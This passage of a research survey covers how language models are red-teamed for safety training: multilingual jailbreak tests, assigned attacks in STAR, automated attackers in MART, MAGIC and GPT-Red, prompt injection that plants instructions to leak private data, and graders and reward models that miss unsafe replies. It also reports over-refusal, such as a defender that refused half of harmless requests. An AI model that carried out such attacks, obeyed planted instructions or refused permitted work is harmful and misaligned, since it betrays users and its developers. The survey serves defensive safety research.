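where a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last term, although a few serious mistranslations produced extreme values. High values clustered in physical harms such as theft and weapons.

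Most of these tests translate English prompts, which can make a language look safer than it is. Lee and colleagues found that, on their own set of 1,235 attacks, models scored about 10 points lower for risk in Korean than in English. When they removed the disguises and asked for the harmful content directly, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. The disguises apparently worked best in their original language. Translated tests may also miss harms that speakers would express in their own way. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that both translated and locally adapted prompts are only weakly connected to models' internal representations of harm in English, though this evidence is correlational.

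### Telling people where to attack

One way to find attacks that annotators miss is to assign part of each attack. DeepMind had given Sparrow's attackers a rule to break, and its successor, Google DeepMind, assigned more than a rule in 2024. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used randomly generated instructions for each of 8,360 conversations, specifying a rule, how hard to push, and a kind of use, such as searching for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group, defined by race, gender or both. The 225 red teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting. The conversations averaged 16 turns.

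To compare coverage, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 attacks, a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON, and real conversations that the users themselves had flagged as undesirable. They mapped all the conversations together by meaning and grouped them into 20 clusters.

STAR's conversations were spread about as widely as those from the open-ended projects. Its three largest clusters held 56% of them, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. The main difference was that STAR's clusters matched its instructions, on gender, race and medicine, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had drifted toward crime and explicit stories without being told to. Specific instructions therefore let the researchers control what the conversations covered without visibly narrowing their range. However, the sources used different models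 and tasks, so this was not a controlled experiment.

All three red teaming projects missed much of what real users had complained about. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations users flagged, but only 1.3% of STAR's and 0.5% of Anthropic's. Some of those complaints may have been about poor answers rather than unsafe ones.

### Whose judgement becomes the label?

Weidinger and colleagues normally gave conversations about a demographic group to annotators who belonged to it. They also collected some ratings from people outside the group for comparison.

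| Rule | Members who thought it was broken | Outsiders who thought it was broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often excused a reply because it contained a refusal or disclaimer, but they also objected more when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark. Red teamers attacking their own group were no more successful than others.

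This difference would almost disappear in an ordinary annotation pool. If members made up 10% of annotators, the combined rate for hate speech would be 41.9%, close to the outsiders' rate, and a reward model trained on those labels would mostly reflect the outsiders' view. STAR also asked annotators to explain their ratings. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. Some disagreements came from different readings of the instructions, such as whether a stereotype in a fictional story counted.

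In later multilingual tests, a language model often makes the recorded judgement. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which agreed with two of the researchers on at least 93% of a sample of 300 replies. Native speakers checked replies in three languages, but the researchers relied on Google Translate for others. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24% of the replies to one subset of its Yoruba prompts were unsafe, but this figure is based on six replies labelled by a language model and not checked by a Yoruba speaker. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes a test that also used human annotators, concludes that people are still needed for subtle harms.

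### Three measures of coverage

The simplest measure is the number of prompts in each category. It shows which named categories are empty, but it misses categories nobody has named and counts near-copies as separate attacks. If a developer counts combinations of categories, each combination may also have very few prompts. With 20 rules, 12 groups, 5 uses and 3 levels of pressure, there would be 3,600 combinations, and STAR's 8,360 conversations would average just over two for each.

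A second measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Prompts with similar embeddings probably have similar meanings, so a low average similarity suggests variety. This measure needs no list of categories and detects near-copies, but it doesn't separate topic from style. In one test in *WildTeaming at Scale*, attacks from two automated methods had almost the same average similarity, 0.527 and 0.530, but one set contained 55 distinct tactics and the other 27. A third method's attacks were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.969, but contained 36 tactics. The STAR map also used whole conversations, so differences in how the models wrote could have separated the sources.

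The third measure is to leave one type of attack out of training and then see how often it succeeds. This is the closest to what developers want to know, but the result depends on the model, the training method and the judge as well as the prompts. A low success rate can also mean that the omitted type resembled one still in the training data, or that the model refuses almost everything. To test each of Meta's six named attack vectors this way, a developer would have to train the safety reward model and the policy six more times.

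## 2024 to 2026: Models write the attacks, and the reward model is attacked too

A fixed set of adversarial prompts becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. Beaver's researchers, for example, had to keep attacking the newest version themselves to find prompts it still failed on. From 2024, researchers increasingly used a second language model to write the attacks, and some retrained that model as the target improved.

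### Four rounds from 2,400 prompts

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, started from about 2,400 prompts that people had written using Llama 2's risk categories and attack styles. They kept about 700 of these for testing. Their attacker and their target began as the same model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with ordinary instruction training. The attacker first learned to read one adversarial prompt and write another of the same category and style. Each round then had four steps:

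- The attacker wrote new prompts modelled on those that had worked in the previous round.
- The target replied, and separate reward models scored each reply for safety and helpfulness.
- If a reply's safety score was low, its prompt went into the attacker's training data.
- If a reply scored well on both measures, it went into the target's training data, and the target learned to imitate it.

Requiring responses to score well on both safety and helpfulness kept out bare refusals. One refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers did not use it.

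The table shows the share of replies that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's crowdworkers | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

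The last row shows that the attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. Once only about one prompt in ten succeeded, the researchers had trouble collecting enough training data for another round. They thought further progress would need people or other attack methods.

The same safety reward model chose the training replies and scored the tests, which probably exaggerated the improvement. Human annotators found that the violation rate on the held-out prompts fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, whereas the reward model's scores imply a fall of 85%. Annotators measured a rate of 4.2% for Meta's own 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was trained on far more human-written data. MART was therefore an efficient way to extend a small collection, but it didn't match the results of a large one. It also trained the target model only by imitation, on single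 messages.

For Llama 3, Meta added model-written attacks to those from its annotators. For some tactics and risk categories, its red team also used an automated attacker that held multi-turn conversations with the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, longer conversations generally led to more harmful replies, and several tactics kept working on successive versions of the model, especially in combination. Meta used the red team's findings to improve its safety training data and its tests. People and automation worked on the same exercises, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the finished model.

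*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) shows more clearly what model-written prompts can do alone. The researchers generated 1,500 adversarial prompts aimed at the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and fine-tuned it on them. The model became safer, including against attacks from other sources, but its helpfulness dropped by 0.5%, which they attribute to training only on adversarial prompts. Meta had already safety-trained this model, so the result shows that automated attacks could find weaknesses that a large human effort had left.

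### Rules and a grader in place of the annotator

When a model writes thousands of attack prompts, somebody has to judge thousands of replies. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues listed what a good reply should contain and had a language model check each reply against the list. They wanted to avoid the guesswork that comes with giving annotators vague instructions. When ranking replies about self-harm, for example, some of their annotators preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

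Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, starts from two written policies. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. The researchers broke the policies down into true-or-false statements about a reply, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". In Constitutional AI, a model had chosen the less harmful of two replies and had to decide for itself what harm meant. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate when each question is narrow.

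For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt and the reply and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The policy's reward is

helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over all the propositions

In an invented example, a user asks for help with a burglary, which calls for a brief refusal. Refusing has a weight of +2, judgemental language −1 and complying −3.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Total reward |
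|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working guide | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | −0.90 |
| A refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| A polite refusal | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.28 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank these replies in the opposite order. The rules also distinguish between the two refusals, which would get the same label if replies were marked only safe or unsafe.

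To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write replies of known quality to each prompt, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply containing the forbidden material. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked these replies correctly, without annotators comparing them. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. By comparison, DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for Sparrow's rules.

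On the 518 replies, the largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy and the smallest averaged 43.8%. The researchers chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it identified forbidden content more precisely.

They summarised each policy with an F1 score that combines safety on unsafe requests with usefulness on safe ones. The policy trained with rules scored 97.1, one with no safety data scored 95.8, and one trained on human safety data scored 91.7. Human data came last because it caused false refusals, which the F1 score weighs as heavily as unsafe replies. A developer who considers one dangerous reply much worse than one needless refusal might rank the policy trained on human data above the one with no safety data. The rules appear to have achieved similar safety to human data with fewer false refusals.

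As with Sparrow, this works only for harms that somebody has written down, and the simplified policy in the experiment had no rules on medical advice.

### An attacker and a defender that train together

MART updated both models by imitation between rounds. In self-play, both models learn by reinforcement learning, and each succeeds when the other fails. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that rewrites a request and a defender that answers the rewritten version. It trains the defender with the attacker held fixed, then the attacker with the defender held fixed, and repeats.

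They first had to train the attacker, because an ordinary chat model often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They used 8,800 disguised requests from SorryBench, a safety benchmark, covering 20 rewriting strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had added reasoning that explained each disguise. For reinforcement learning, they drew 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests from the model-written collection WildTeaming produced.

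The safety classifier Qwen3Guard supplies the reward. The defender gains or loses points both for whether its reply is safe and for whether it was right to refuse. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are as follows.

| Original request | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | −2 |
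| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this number, plus a bonus for using the right format. On a harmless request, it scores higher if it makes the request look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse. The defender therefore gets new borderline prompts as well as new attacks.

Wen and colleagues compared their defender with the original Qwen2.5-7B chat model and with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which a single model plays both roles. They also tested five kinds of automated attack not used in training. GPT-4o judged these results, so they don't depend on the classifier that supplied the reward.

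| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG, which computes a string to add to the request | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR, in which a model keeps rewriting the request | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP, which searches a tree of rewrites | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
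| AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects and combines strategies | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against MAGIC in every row, which is good evidence that its robustness carried over to unfamiliar methods. Still, the strongest attack worked more than half the time. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%. The researchers prove that at the game's equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt, as long as one exists, so training stopped well short of equilibrium.

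Removing parts of the method gave a more surprising result. The next table shows it for disguised requests from the WildTeaming collection, with Qwen3Guard as the judge.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that stays fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% |
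| Attacker that keeps learning (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The defender was safer on this test without an adaptive attacker. But with no attacker at all, it refused half of the harmless requests, presumably because it had learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. The adaptive attacker produced a better balance between safety and answering harmless requests, much as adding borderline prompts to a fixed collection does.

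### OpenAI scales up the attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play on a far larger scale at OpenAI. OpenAI trained the attacker model with roughly as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker model was also trained, though less, on jailbreaks of the kind that annotators write.

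The system was built from ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, and its attacker was trained starting from GPT-5.5. The system gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data, and a place in the task where it may insert text. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. If automated checks find that the attack breaks the rules, the attacker earns no reward. Otherwise, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the task.

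For jailbreaks, a grader scores the defender's reply by comparing it with the most harmful answer imaginable. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The researchers added two filters to block ways the attacker might cheat. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would tell the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

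In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The narrowing resembles Anthropic's problem with crowdworkers who reused a template, and suggests that automated attackers also need an incentive for variety.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on human-designed scenarios from a public prompt injection competition in 2025. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could write only one attack and couldn't test it. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may be able to find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

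OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To see whether the protection carried over, the researchers:

- trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half
- kept one dataset from each area, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training
- had GPT-Red make fresh attacks in the competition's scenarios
- reran the attacks that human competitors had written

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in the first two tests. Fresh attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. The model resisted all of the human-written attacks, after a person corrected one grading error, but that was the easiest test because those attacks were aimed at older models.

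On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 was robust 95.9% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 5.2%, but the two models differ in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to GPT-Red alone. A smaller controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained defenders against different attackers, and the defender that faced a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those that faced fixed attackers, even when a fixed attacker could test its drafts. These results support training against an adaptive attacker. But this experiment and most of the GPT-5.6 tests concern prompt injection, so they provide little evidence on whether such an attacker can replace annotators who write requests for dangerous advice.

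### When the reward model misses it too

More attacks won't help if the reward model gives high scores to the unsafe replies they produce. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that expose this problem. A language model called the Safety Mentor builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. A judge model rates the policy's own reply from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), while the reward model scores the Safety Mentor's two replies. The possible outcomes are as follows.

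| | Reward model penalises the harmful reply | Reward model gives it a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own reply is safe | No failure | Type A: the reward model is wrong |
| Policy's own reply is unsafe | Type B: the policy is wrong | Type C: both are wrong |

Type C is the most serious because policy optimisation would make the unsafe reply more common. Type A is less urgent, but it could turn into type C if the policy later starts producing the kind of reply that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

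ARES learns which ingredients tend to work. After a successful attack, it multiplies the weight of each ingredient by

1 + 0.2 × (harm rating / 5) + 0.2 × (reward score / 40)

with the last fraction limited to 1. A reply with a harm rating of 5 and a reward score of 20 therefore raises the weights by 30%, which makes the same topic or persona more likely to appear again. Related ingredients get a boost as well, and a cap stops any one of them from taking over.

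Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model using failures of types A and C, then optimise the policy on the prompts from types B and C. Reusing the prompts while the reward model was still wrong would reinforce the mistake. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and examples that discourage needless refusal.

The test used a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. All three versions in the table had ordinary helpfulness training. The version in the middle column also had the same two-stage repair, but with 10,800 general pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF instead of the 4,000 targeted examples.

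| Test | No safety repair | PKU-SafeRLHF data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe replies, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

The targeted data worked better, although there was less of it. ARES did better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, even on test prompts from that dataset.

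Other versions show what each part contributed.

| Version | Safe, StrongReject | Safe, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97% | 95% | 10% |
| Ingredients drawn evenly, without learning | 91% | 88% | – |
| Policy repaired, reward model left alone | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| No data against needless refusal | 99% | – | 19% |
| No general helpfulness data | 96% | – | 14% |

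The version that didn't repair the reward model used 3,000 prompts and the full method used 4,000, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the full method had already reached 91% on HarmBench with 2,000 examples. The amount of data therefore can't explain the gap, and repairing the reward model probably helped. These results are for one small policy, and a larger reward model might have fewer mistakes to repair.

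When the researchers attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, though the policy had trained on prompts built from the same ingredients. Liang and colleagues say the remaining failures were mostly ambiguous cases, and that eliminating them would lead to many more refusals. They also acknowledge that ARES covers only single messages and doesn't defend against strings computed by methods like GCG.

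### A score that credits the wrong attack

Scoring mistakes can affect the attacker as well as the policy model. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia by training an attacker against the filters around a financial-services model. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. An attack receives more reward the further the system's reply departs from the bank's policy, and training compares each attack with the others for the same goal.

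Suppose eleven attacks each earn a reward of 0.1, and a twelfth, which failed, earns 0.9 because the judge made a mistake. Under the researchers' formula, the twelfth attack gets an advantage of more than +2, while the others get about −0.2. The attacker will then write more attacks like the twelfth and fewer like the others, even though some of those may have been closer to working.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An attack meant to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector may leave the data out, so the detector correctly finds nothing. Or the judge may flag a real fault in the reply that is unrelated to the attack's goal. If the goal was to obtain investment advice and the reply reveals an email address instead, the attack has exposed a problem, but the attacker learns something false about how to get investment advice.

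The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. They picked out 274 attacks that it had counted as successful but whose written explanations looked doubtful. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. A separate scoring model, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 (81%). Jev was generally stricter than Opus, but it rejected only about a third of all the successes Opus had recorded, so it did seem to pick out these mistakes.

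Another scoring model, Laya, agreed with Opus 52.7% of the time before training on Opus's labels and 92.3% afterwards. High agreement alone is a poor reason to trust Laya, since a model can reach it by copying Opus's errors. The 274 cases were chosen because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how often Opus was wrong overall. The researchers rescored old attacks without training a new attacker, so they showed that false rewards occur but not how much those rewards harm training.

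The same errors could harm a defender trained by self-play. If the judge counts a harmless reply as a successful attack, the defender is penalised and may start refusing similar requests.

### What people still write and check

People no longer have to write the initial prompts. They wrote the ones for MART, but language models wrote the requests that MAGIC's attacker learned to disguise, and ARES assembles its prompts from lists. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these lists limit what ARES can cover.

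Specialists still attack models directly. Llama 3's red team included experts in cybersecurity and people who knew the sensitive issues in particular countries and languages. Meta ran separate sessions with child safety experts and used them to extend its tests. Wallace and colleagues list human red teamers, prompted language models and real attacks on products as sources of the attacks that developers use in reinforcement learning. They argue that collections of attacks from these sources are too small, because a model soon overfits to them. They don't say how much of GPT-5.6's safety training still came from people.

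Someone also has to decide what the grader should look for. Mu and colleagues leave this step out of their work and assume that the relevant people have already agreed on which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond. Setting these rules is a different job from choosing the safer of two replies, and a mistake in a rule affects every reply the rule covers.

People also check the graders, usually on small samples. For ARES, three security researchers labelled 100 replies. They agreed with the judge on every reply it had labelled safe and on 96% of those it had labelled unsafe. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports lower agreement. People agreed with one another on 83% of safety labels, with GPT-4 on 81%, and with the safety classifier Llama Guard on 78%. Both models came close to the human rate, but these figures don't show which label is right in the disputed cases.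 When Meta prepared training data for a later version of Llama Guard, it found that both people and models had much more trouble judging users' prompts than judging replies. Human labels were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially on borderline prompts.
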